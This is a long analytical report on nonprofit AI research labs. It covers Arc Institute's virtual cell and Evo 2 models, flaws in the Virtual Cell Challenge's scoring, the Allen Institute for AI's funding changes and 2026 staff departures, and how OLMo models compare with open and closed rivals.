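Arc's largest AI project is the virtual cell, a model that would predict how a human cell responds to a drug or to a change in one of its genes. Researchers could try thousands of treatments on a computer and test only the most promising in a laboratory. Arc believes the main obstacle is a lack of data, so it plans to run more than a billion cell experiments and train a series of models on the results. The Audacious Project's *Arc Institute* forecasts that a model will be accurate enough to replace slow laboratory searches by 2029.

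Arc's original pledges weren't enough to fund the virtual cell, so it applied to the Audacious Project, the group of donors that had earlier supported Baker's institute. When Arc announced the grant, Konermann called the virtual cell "beyond the scale that a single donor could support". This is probably true of the donors Arc already had, but it can't be true of every donor, because HHMI has committed $500 million to AI from its own funds, and Biohub's *Virtual Biology Initiative* offers $100 million to outside researchers for similar work.

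The Audacious donors committed $1.03 billion in total to the projects they chose for 2025. Neither Arc's announcement nor the Audacious Project's description of the work gives Arc's share. Since 2018 the donors have put more than $7 billion into 70 projects, an average of about $100 million each. That average is only a rough guide to Arc's share, since Baker's institute got less than half as much.

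The grant's purpose may matter more than its size. The grant is for the virtual cell, so Arc presumably can't use it to keep its other laboratories open if the pledges run short. Arc could then have plenty of money for its AI project but too little for the scientists it promised to free from fundraising.

Arc also shares the cost of data with partners. In January 2026 it agreed with Biohub and the company Tahoe Therapeutics to measure more than 120 million cells, with each of the three committing several million dollars, according to Biohub (2026). They plan to release the data openly.

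### Evo 2 and AlphaGenome

Arc's best-known model, Evo 2, works much like a chatbot's language model, with DNA bases in place of words. It reads a stretch of DNA and predicts the next base. Brixi and colleagues (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe training it on about 9 trillion bases from across the tree of life. Because harmful mutations tend to die out, a model that has seen enough genomes can estimate how damaging a mutation is from how improbable it makes the sequence:

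*score* = log *P*(mutated sequence) − log *P*(normal sequence)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation breaks something. Nobody has to tell the model which mutations cause disease.

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, or weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which here means each base. With 9.3 trillion bases, this gives

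6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says the training took several months on more than 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Arc used through Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's researchers and engineers also worked on the project. Three months on 2,000 chips is about 4.3 million chip-hours, or roughly $9 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is about a tenth of what Arc spent in 2024, so Arc could have afforded it, whoever paid. Nvidia's engineers may have been harder to replace, because Arc's head of machine learning earned $407,000 that year and a large AI company can easily pay more.

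Particle.news' *Evo 2, an Open DNA Foundation Model, Debuts in Nature* reports that Evo 2 classified mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90% accuracy. In AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026), Nvidia's Anthony Costa says that Evo 2 generalises across more known biology than any other model. Nvidia helped to build Evo 2, so this is not an independent opinion. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that the model was the largest fully open AI model in biology when Arc released it in February 2025. This would make Arc a leader in scale and openness, but it does not show how accurate Evo 2 is compared with private models.

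Evo 2's obvious commercial rival is Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which can also process a million bases at a time. DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on laboratory measurements from human and mouse tissues so that it could predict how active a gene will be in a particular tissue. Evo 2 learned only from DNA and has no information about the cell in which a mutation occurs, so it gives the mutation the same score in the liver as in the brain. But it covers bacteria and plants as well as animals, and it can generate new DNA.

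DeepMind has since improved on the first version of AlphaGenome. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues tested how well the new model finds variants that change a gene's activity in particular types of cell. At a threshold where 90% of its picks were correct, it found twice as many of these variants as earlier models did. Evo 2 could hardly compete at this without data on cells. But AlphaGenome can't design a bacterial genome, so each model leads at something the other's developers didn't attempt. Arc's position is respectable for a charity, but it falls short of sustained leading-edge work.

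### Does State beat simple arithmetic?

Arc released State, its first virtual cell model, in June 2025. State predicts changes in a cell's transcriptome, the set of RNA copies the cell has made of its genes, which shows roughly how active each gene is. Measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after a treatment. State therefore predicts how a treatment would shift the transcriptomes of a whole group of cells.

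One part of State learned to summarise a cell from measurements of 167 million untreated cells. The other part learned how drugs and genetic changes alter those summaries, using more than 100 million treated cells from 70 cell lines. Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026) repeats Arc's report that State beats every published method at its task, and describes this as settled.

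It isn't settled, because complicated models in this field often predict less accurately than very simple ones. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) describes a test in which seven AI models predicted what happens when researchers activate two genes at once. All seven made larger errors than a simple sum of the known effects of activating each gene alone, and none did better than a prediction that nothing would change. State was not among the seven, and critics say the test's measures of error were badly calibrated.

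Nathan LaPierre, who entered Arc's own prediction contest, tested State against a form of ridge regression, a standard statistical method from 1970. LaPierre's version, described in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, assumes that if disabling two genes had similar effects in other cells, it will have similar effects in the new ones. It beat State and every other AI model LaPierre tried.

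State and the regression tended to succeed and fail on the same genes. LaPierre suspects that State mostly learns the same similarities using much more computation, but can't prove it. The tests used the contest's data and measures, which Arc had not specifically designed State for, so State could still be better at other tasks.

### The contest that random data could win

Arc set up the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025 to give virtual cell modelling an equivalent of CASP, the protein structure prediction contest. The organisers used CRISPR interference to turn down 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. They gave the contestants some of the results and asked them to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and BioMap Research won the $100,000 first prize.

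The scoring was badly flawed. Three measures counted equally, and for each of them a team got 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than a baseline, which was the average effect of all the genes in the training data. One measure was the average size of a team's errors, *E*. In simplified form, its score was

max(0, 1 − *E*(team) / *E*(baseline))

Almost every team did worse than the baseline on this measure and got 0. Since the score couldn't fall any lower, they had no reason to keep their errors small. LaPierre calculated that BioMap's errors, the smallest in the top ten, were more than 37 times the baseline's. Without the floor at zero, BioMap would have scored below −36, and its average would have been below −11 even with perfect scores on the other two measures.

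Large errors even helped with the second measure, which checked whether a prediction was closer to the true effect of its own gene than to the effects of other genes. In LaPierre's example, turning down gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1, and turning down gene B raises it by 0.1. A correct prediction of 1 for gene A is closer to A's true effect than to B's by 0.9. A prediction of 10 is far too high, but it is also closer to A's by 0.9, so it scores just as well. A cautious prediction of 0.55 scores worse because it is equally far from both.

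The third measure compared lists of genes whose activity had changed. LaPierre split the real data in half and scored one half against the other. The score was only about 39%, because many of the supposed changes were random noise.

Contestants soon noticed this. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that simple transformations could multiply a team's score, and that random numbers transformed the same way sometimes beat the top models. One team called its entry "Leaderboard Hacker". A ridge regression from the company Turbine came 15th, and *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* (pablormier) describes a model that trained in minutes.

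Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines. During the contest, the organisers added a second $100,000 prize for the team with the best average rank on seven measures. The company Altos Labs won it.

### The 2026 contest

For 2026 the organisers made the task harder and replaced the scoring method. The new score combines six measures, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), and Nvidia helped to develop the scoring software. Contestants had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines for which they had seen no such results. They could use any data from other cells, but they knew only what the test cells looked like before the genes were turned down.

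The sequencing company Illumina won Arc's virtual cell competition with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263. The second- and seventh-place scores differed by only 0.0198.

The order of the runners-up means little. Arc found that changing how a team turned its average predictions into simulated individual cells could move its score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place. This effect is much too small to explain Illumina's lead.

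All the leading teams whose methods are known started with results from experiments on the same genes in other cells, then adjusted them. They could do this because public data from two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes in the test. Even Xaira, which had trained a large AI model on 37 million cells, combined the model's predictions with results from earlier experiments.

The adjustments were not very good. Arc analysed the ten best models in the practice round and found that each model's predictions for different kinds of cell were too alike, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with a real figure of 0.55. Turning down one gene typically changes the activity of 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said at the award ceremony that current models add little to what a biologist could already learn from a real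 measurement in another cell line. Arc has three years left to reach the accuracy that the Audacious Project expects by 2029.

Arc holds the answers and couldn't fairly compete, so the contest can't show whether its model, State, leads the field. The contest gives some support to Arc's view that data is the main obstacle. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. Arc plans a dataset of similar size, but Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, can build one without asking donors.

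Arc's data could still be valuable because nonprofit researchers will be able to use it for free. FlowState, a two-person team with no laboratory and no private data, finished ahead of Xaira after spending much of its effort cleaning up 222 public datasets from 128 studies. Those studies had used different methods and even different names for the same genes.

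## What happened to the Allen Institute for AI after its founder died?

Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014 and died in October 2018 without giving it an endowment. His estate continued to fund it, and Ai2 grew. In the spring of 2026, soon after a new foundation became its main funder, Ai2's chief executive and the core of the team that built its language models left for Microsoft.

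The change of funder is an obvious possible reason for the departures, but frontier AI had also become so expensive that these people might have left any charity. Anyone planning a nonprofit lab would want to know which mattered more, because a better funding agreement could solve only the first problem.

### From Allen's company to Allen's estate

Allen first paid for Ai2 through Vulcan, the holding company for his investments and projects, but hardly any of that money appears in Ai2's early tax filings. The original charity had net assets of $15,692 at the end of 2016, according to ProPublica's *Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. In 2018 it spent about $709,000, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, took no salary from it. Vulcan or another part of Allen's business was presumably paying almost everyone directly.

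More complete figures are available from 2021, for a second charity with nearly the same name. They come from ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. The last column shows net assets divided by that year's spending.

| Year | Contributions received | Spending | Net assets at year-end | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $53.0 million | $43.6 million | $10.2 million | 2.8 |
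| 2022 | $103.0 million | $97.3 million | $15.9 million | 2.0 |
| 2023 | $110.5 million | $110.9 million | $18.1 million | 2.0 |
| 2024 | $203.7 million | $145.4 million | $81.5 million | 6.7 |

Ai2's spending more than tripled in three years. Some of the growth came from Vulcan, which arranged to move its environmental and conservation projects into Ai2 in September 2021. Ai2's announcement (2021) featured a climate modelling team and EarthRanger, a system of radios, vehicle trackers and camera traps. Cosmic Log's *Allen Institute for AI expands its frontiers* (2021) reports that Bill Hilf, then Vulcan's chief executive, described the transfer as part of carrying out instructions Allen had left. The transfer gave Ai2 a large group doing applied work alongside the researchers who built models.

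Contributions made up at least 99% of Ai2's revenue every year, and in 2023 it earned one dollar in dividends. *Inside the AI2 Incubator*, an article from the Seattle technology news site GeekWire, reported that the founder's estate was providing more than 95% of Ai2's roughly $100 million in funding for 2022. Other gifts were far smaller. A 26-month grant of $750,952 that the Gates Foundation made in 2023 to improve public understanding of AI would have paid for about two and a half days of Ai2's work.

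Etzioni told GeekWire that the estate had committed to support Ai2 in perpetuity. A ten-year plan, still under discussion, would set the amounts for 2023 to 2033, on the assumption that the estate's payments would rise above $100 million a year. Vulcan referred GeekWire's questions about the funding back to Ai2, so the public account of the promise came from the institute that would receive the money. It's unclear whether the estate ever signed the plan. Etzioni stepped down at the end of September 2022.

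Allen never gave Ai2 an endowment, probably because he didn't need to. An endowment with a 4% annual payout would need about $3.6 billion to cover Ai2's 2024 budget. A living billionaire can cover such a budget each year without giving up that much capital, and can change the amount or the direction whenever he likes. After Allen died, much of his fortune was in assets that take time to sell, including two professional sports teams that his estate was still selling in 2026. When the estate did put billions of dollars into a permanent institution, it chose a foundation that gives grants in several fields.

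### The Fund for Science and Technology

That foundation is the Fund for Science and Technology, which the estate created in 2022 and launched publicly in August 2025 with $3.1 billion. It supports bioscience, the environment and AI for the public good, and it planned to give away at least $500 million in its first four years. Halverson's *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants* names four first grantees, all in Seattle, and Ai2 is not among them.

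GeekWire describes the Fund for Science and Technology as Ai2's primary backer, but the size of its support isn't public. Ai2 isn't among the recipients of the grants that the Fund had announced by April 2026. The Fund's *About Us* page lists Ai2 as one of the organisations that Allen and his sister Jody established, alongside the Allen Institute, a separate biology institute that Allen founded in 2003.

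The Fund's size alone would have put pressure on Ai2. Private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, which is $155 million on the Fund's $3.1 billion. Ai2 spent $145 million in 2024, so covering its whole budget would have left only about $10 million of that minimum for bioscience and the environment. Even without a preference for applied work, the Fund's directors would have had to decide which parts of Ai2 to support.

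This pressure may ease. Allen directed that the proceeds from selling his sports teams go to philanthropy, and GeekWire expects the Fund to oversee much of the money. In March 2026 the National Basketball Association approved the sale of the Portland Trail Blazers, at a reported value of $4.25 billion, and the Seattle Seahawks football team could bring more than $9 billion. If half of that total reached the Fund, a 5% payout would rise to nearly $490 million a year. The Fund, rather than Ai2, owns the endowment Allen left. Bishop (2026), in *Tech Moves*, reported in September that the Fund had hired its first chief investment officer, Jane Dietze from Brown University.

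The same few people have held senior positions at both the Fund and Ai2. Jody Allen leads the estate, chairs the Fund's board and sits on Ai2's. Ai2's tax filing for 2024 lists her as a director, but those for 2021 to 2023 do not. Hilf, who once ran Vulcan, chairs Ai2. According to Granted AI, a site that copies foundations' tax records, the Fund's 2023 filing lists him as vice president and treasurer and Alison Ivey as secretary. Ivey was Ai2's secretary in 2021.

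Apart from Jody Allen, Hilf and the chief executive, Ai2's directors in 2025 came from the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and venture capital firms, according to GeekWire's *What's next for the Allen Institute for AI*. They outnumbered Allen and Hilf. But Ai2's net assets at the end of 2024 covered less than seven months' spending, so a board that quarrelled with the Fund would have had little time to find another funder. Howard Hughes's death eventually led a court to appoint new trustees at HHMI, who then turned its company into an endowment. Paul Allen left clearer instructions, so nobody had to go to court, and Ai2 remained dependent on its funder.

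### The exits of 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its roughly 200 staff that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, would leave the next day. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was leaving too. Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months. He said Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on compute. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money.

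He added that Ai2 had full funding for everything planned for 2026 and would continue with OLMo, its family of fully open language models. Peter Clark, one of Ai2's first employees, became interim chief executive, as he had after Etzioni left.

Later that month, GeekWire reported that Farhadi and Lebrecht were joining Microsoft, along with two of Ai2's leading researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led OLMo, and Krishna had led Molmo, a family of models that handle images as well as text. Microsoft had formed a "Superintelligence" team the previous November, partly to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, was on Ai2's board in 2025, but GeekWire doesn't connect him with the hiring.

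Unnamed sources told GeekWire that the Fund was moving Ai2 from overall annual funding to a proposal-based process. They said they expected future support to favour real-world applications over building open foundation models (general models that others can adapt). GeekWire concluded that the shift helped explain why model builders were leaving.

A spokesperson for the Fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the Fund was still developing its wider strategies. The spokesperson didn't address how the Fund pays Ai2, and so neither confirmed nor denied the report. By May, GeekWire was stating the switch to proposals as fact.

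If the report is right, the Fund replaced core funding with something closer to a series of restricted gifts. The Fund's staff would judge each project, including OLMo, and a team whose proposal failed would have to find money elsewhere. This doesn't strictly break the promise Etzioni described, because a funder can support an institute forever while choosing every year which of its projects to pay for.

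Such a process is a poor fit for training large models, because plans change along the way. Nathan Lambert, who led the later stages of OLMo's training, describes one change in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. The team had hoped to release OLMo 3 by June or July of 2025, but it missed that date, got a chance to train a bigger model, and took it. With a project grant, it might have had to ask the funder to accept a later and larger model than it had proposed.

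The departures continued through the spring. In May, GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft and named six more researchers:

- Luca Soldaini
- Kyle Lo
- Dirk Groeneveld
- Pete Walsh
- Matt Jordan
- Jake Poznanski

Ten people left, about 5% of Ai2's staff of 200, including the core of the OLMo team. An Ai2 spokesperson called this "a small number of departures". Lambert left in June and now runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for open research on frontier AI, according to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*.

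The Fund was also losing people. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's former chief executive, left its board in March. Its first chief executive, Lynda Stuart, who had previously led David Baker's Institute for Protein Design, stepped down on May 8, nine months after the Fund's launch. GeekWire reported no reason. Two of the Fund's executives took over temporarily. Ai2 was adapting to a new way of asking for money while both it and its funder had temporary leaders.

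### Ai2 under Peter Clark

Clark set out his plans in a Q&A that Ai2 published on May 4. He emphasised longer-term research, open models, and applied AI in scientific discovery, environmental science and embodied AI (AI for robots). He also said Allen had wanted Ai2 to take a longer view and work in the open.

Ai2's output since then fits that list. In October it released new open training code for large models and a smaller model that writes scientific reports with citations. In November it released a simulated world for robot learning, according to its news page. That page lists no new chief executive, and AI Engineer's *Open AI research and independent AI publishing*, a directory entry with figures from August, still lists Clark as interim chief executive. As far as Ai2 has announced, he is still in charge, almost nine months after taking over.

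A recent job advertisement suggests how OLMo might survive under a funder that prefers applications. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers $159,650 a year for work on CellOLMo, a joint project with scientists at the Allen Institute. The project will combine an open language model with measurements of brain cells, starting with data on Alzheimer's disease. The researcher will test whether adding knowledge from biological texts gives better predictions than training only on the cell data. This is research on language models, but it uses a general model and doesn't replace the work of building the next one.

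### Other people's money

Ai2's largest known funding from outside the Allen organisations is for a five-year project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to contribute $75 million, and Nvidia added $77 million in support. NSF says Ai2 will use the money to build fully open models for American scientists, trained on scientific papers and data. The first uses will include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do. Teams at four universities share the funding.

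Ai2 told GeekWire that most of the money would pay for compute. Nvidia's $77 million contribution includes its own HGX B300 computers and software, so some of it isn't cash. The project averages $30.4 million a year, about a fifth of Ai2's 2024 spending. Ai2 can't use this money for conservation or to offset cuts the Fund might make elsewhere.

The grant also goes mainly on chips, so Ai2 has to find most of its researchers' pay from other sources. Salaries and executive pay came to $55 million in 2022, 57% of its spending that year. Farhadi earned $2.1 million in 2024, and Hajishirzi earned $633,000 in 2023.

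In May 2026 Ai2 started using the project's computing cluster outside Austin, Texas, which has Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. By then Hajishirzi, one of the project's leaders, had left for Microsoft with much of the team that might have made the best use of the cluster. Noah Smith, the University of Washington professor who heads the project overall, stayed. GeekWire reports that the project's research had already improved OLMo and Molmo. Ai2 expected the project's first major model about 18 months after the project began, around early 2027.

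Google is funding a narrower project through its charity, Google.org, with a grant of about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 will turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead. It plans to add the ocean to the model and make the predictions reliable in a warmer world. The grant and credits together equal about 17 days of Ai2's spending in 2024.

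Wider support may have helped Ai2 become a public charity. For 2023 and 2024 it filed the tax return for private foundations, as one might expect of a charity with a single dominant donor. Holdings' *The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* now lists it as a public charity, under a ruling dated August 2025, the month of the NSF award.

The Fund, meanwhile, has spent heavily on AI elsewhere. In September 2026 it gave $95 million to AI BioDesign, a project of the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, but not Ai2. Baker is one of its two scientific leaders. According to UW Medicine's *AI BioDesign project aims to adapt nature’s design rules*, AI models will propose new biological designs, and scientists will build and test the designs and use the results to improve the models. The project will release open models, so the Fund evidently doesn't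 object to building models as such. It seems to prefer models made for a particular scientific purpose, which is consistent with what GeekWire's sources said.

### Was it the funder or the cost?

Hilf's explanation is certainly true, but incomplete. Companies were spending billions of dollars a year at the frontier, while Ai2 spent $145 million on everything. An endowment of $3.6 billion would have provided the same $145 million with more security. If Farhadi wanted to train models at the largest scale, no arrangement the Allen estate was likely to offer would have kept him.

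Microsoft was also recruiting from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A foundation's request for proposals can't explain why researchers left those labs, so some of Ai2's losses would probably have happened anyway. After Farhadi moved, he could also recommend the people he knew best. Lambert, who considered industry jobs before leaving, thinks money attracts many scientists to companies and doesn't blame those who go.

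But cost doesn't explain the timing very well. The frontier was already far beyond Ai2's budget when Farhadi returned from Apple in 2023, and most of this team stayed through three generations of OLMo. They had built a reputation for efficient, fully open models without matching the companies' spending. Something made that work less attractive in late 2025 or early 2026. Lambert wrote that after OLMo 3 "it was clear that some changes were coming", and that he never got another big project of his own started. He doesn't mention the Fund, and he says Ai2 still has plenty of resources, but he was on the team, and according to his signed account the change came before the resignations.

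The NSF and Nvidia project weakens the case for blaming the funder. It was meant to provide compute for open models until 2030, whatever the Fund decided, yet Hajishirzi left it within eight months. The project may have covered chips better than salaries. Or $30 million a year may have looked small beside what Microsoft could offer, which would again favour the cost explanation.

Ai2 was turning to applied work months before the Fund launched. Early in 2025, Farhadi told GeekWire that Ai2 wanted to learn how to get from a model to a solution, and he pointed to its work with cancer centres. Jody Allen had a leading role in the estate and then in the Fund, so the people in charge changed less than the terms of Ai2's funding did.

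Everyone who has offered an explanation has a stake in which one is believed. Hilf chairs Ai2 and has been an officer of the Fund, so he can more comfortably blame the price of chips than the foundation whose money Ai2 depends on. GeekWire's sources may have been people who wanted the old arrangement back.

Cost is probably the main reason Farhadi left, and the new terms probably made it easier for the OLMo team to follow him. Even researchers who are content to work behind the frontier need to know that there will be a next model. Ai2 could have promised that with an endowment, or even a signed ten-year plan, but in March 2026 the most Hilf could say was that the current year's programmes were funded. The Fund's decisions for 2027 will be better evidence than any of these accounts, especially if Ai2 asks it to pay for another general-purpose OLMo.

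## How close did the Allen Institute for AI come to the frontier?

The latest general-purpose OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released in December 2025, was about as good as open-weight models of the same size from eight months before. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but not the training data.) The best closed models, whose weights companies keep private, had reached similar scores a year to eighteen months earlier. But Ai2 publishes far more than those companies do, and it may be ahead in a few narrower fields, such as satellite images. Whether another general-purpose OLMo would be worth the Fund's money depends partly on how good the earlier ones were.

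### What a fully open release contains

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and adapt it. But the weights are billions of numbers, and on their own they reveal little about how the developer produced them. For OLMo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list what else Ai2 released:

- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training
- the training text, and the larger pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from which Ai2 selected most of it
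- the code for cleaning the data and for training and testing the models
- logs of the training runs

The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry provides some outside confirmation of this. It links to the data for each stage of the base model's training and classes that data as released and documented.

Researchers value OLMo's training data most when they want to know why a model gives a right answer. A model that solves a maths problem may have worked it out, or the problem may have been in its training text. Researchers had trouble telling which was true of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some found that rewarding Qwen for the wrong things improved its maths scores about as much as rewarding it for correct answers. One explanation was that the test problems were already in its training text, but nobody outside Alibaba could check, whereas anyone can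 search OLMo's training text.

Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that matches a model's answer to passages in its training data. The developer Simon Willison, who tried the tool, quoted Ai2's description of it as showing where the model "may have learned" something. A matching passage doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

Full openness also lets outsiders repeat the work. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the smaller OLMo 3 model from scratch on Google's own chips. They wanted to test their software, and they used Ai2's published logs and scores as the reference for a correct run.

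### OLMo, Tülu 3 and answers that a program can check

The first OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model released in February 2024, was weak for its time. It scored about 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 had scored 44% in 2020. *OLMo* (2024) presented the model as narrowing the gap to models like Meta's Llama 2, which was then seven months old.

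Tülu 3, from autumn 2024, was more ambitious. It was a recipe for post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead the project, wrote in Interconnects that the team took Meta's Llama 3 base model and tried to post-train it better than Meta had. The Tülu 3 paper also named a now-standard method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

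Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers usually trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and rewarded the first model for answers the second scored highly. RLVR replaces the second model with a program that checks whether the answer is right.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. The model writes eight solutions, and two of them end in 24. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each solution then gets

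*advantage* = *reward* − *average reward of the group*

which is +0.75 for the two right solutions and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. Training adjusts the weights so that the steps in the right solutions become more probable and those in the wrong ones less so. Over many thousands of questions, the model learns habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking its own work.

If the eight solutions are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The OLMo 3 team therefore wrote its software to keep generating solutions until it had a full batch with nonzero advantages.

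The method works for mathematics, for code that a program can test, and for instructions such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs". It can't grade an essay, and it rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

Ai2 named the method, but other labs benefited from it first. In September 2024 OpenAI had announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, but didn't publish how it was trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and explained much of the method. Ai2 released its first large reasoning model ten months after R1. Lambert admits that the team was "too slow to react", even though it had been doing similar work on Tülu 3.

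### What OLMo 3 cost and how it scored

Ai2 released OLMo 3 on November 20, 2025, as models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. OLMo 3.1, an improved version of the larger model, followed on December 12, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*.

The larger model first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Two later stages added about 0.3 trillion tokens, chosen to improve its mathematics and coding and to help it handle long documents. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Arc's Evo 2, the training took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as Evo 2.

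Ettinger and colleagues report that the whole process, including post-training, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to

1,024 × 24 × 56 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

Turning OLMo 3 into OLMo 3.1 took another 21 days on 224 chips, or about $0.23 million at the same price. The combined cost is only about 2% of what Ai2 spent in 2024. It excludes the many experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. It also excludes salaries, and the paper has more than 60 authors.

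The table gives some of the scores Ettinger and colleagues measured. Qwen 3 32B dates from April 2025 and Qwen 3 VL 32B, which also handles images, from October 2025. The last row is a simple average of the scores on all 16 tests they ran.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
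| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Average of 16 tests | 39.2 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 77.8 |

OLMo 3.1 is much better than OLMo 2. It also scores slightly higher than Qwen 3 32B on average, but only because of IFBench, a test that Ai2 designed. Without IFBench, Qwen 3 leads by about one point. Matching Qwen was still an achievement, since Ai2 used about a sixth as many training tokens.

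Ai2 owed some of that achievement to other developers. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* explains that the team trained the model partly on answers from those developers' models, both open and closed. In one stage, the team trained OLMo 3 to prefer answers from Qwen 3 32B over answers to the same questions from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller. This is a legitimate and inexpensive way to catch up, but Ai2, like the protein researchers who rebuilt AlphaFold, depended on others having done the work first.

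OLMo 3.1 was far behind the best closed models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro two days before OLMo 3 and reported scores of 95% on AIME 2025, 92% on GPQA's hardest questions and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think*, which copies scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists 77%, 59% and 6% for OLMo 3.1 on the same tests. The first two scores are close to those Ai2 reported, so Ai2 doesn't seem to have inflated them.

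LLMBase also lists a score of zero for OLMo 3 on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can finish long tasks on a computer by itself. It lists zeros on two other tests, which may mean that the model and the tests were incompatible. But Ai2 had built OLMo 3 mainly to reason and answer questions, while companies were increasingly focusing on agents.

### How many months behind?

The table estimates how far Ai2's main language models lagged by counting the months between each model's release and that of the first well-known model with a similar score. It compares them first with open-weight models of similar size and then with closed models of any size. The closed comparisons use MMLU for the first OLMo and GPQA for the other two, with the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic or the test's designers published. Testers ask the questions in slightly different ways, so the lags could easily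 be off by a few months.

| Ai2 model | Similar open-weight model | Lag | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (February 2024) | none: Llama 2 (July 2023) was better | over 7 months | none: GPT-3 (June 2020) was better | over 40 months |
| OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 9 months | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 24 months |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (December 2025) | Qwen 3 32B (April 2025) | 8 months | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 months |

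Ai2 would have estimated a shorter lag for OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) called the models competitive with Qwen 2.5, which was newer than Gemma 2. But when Ettinger and colleagues later tested the 32-billion-parameter versions of both, Qwen 2.5 scored 80% on a set of mathematics problems and OLMo 2 scored 49%. Ai2 also described OLMo 2 32B as the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. The claim was true, but GPT-4o mini was a cheap model, then eight months old, and OpenAI had better ones.

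The lag also varies by subject. In competition mathematics, where RLVR helps most, OLMo 3.1 was only about a year behind. It scored 81% on AIME 2024, between OpenAI's o1 (74%), fully released in December 2024, and o3-mini (87%), released in January 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 6%, still less than the best models had scored when the paper introducing the test came out in early 2025.

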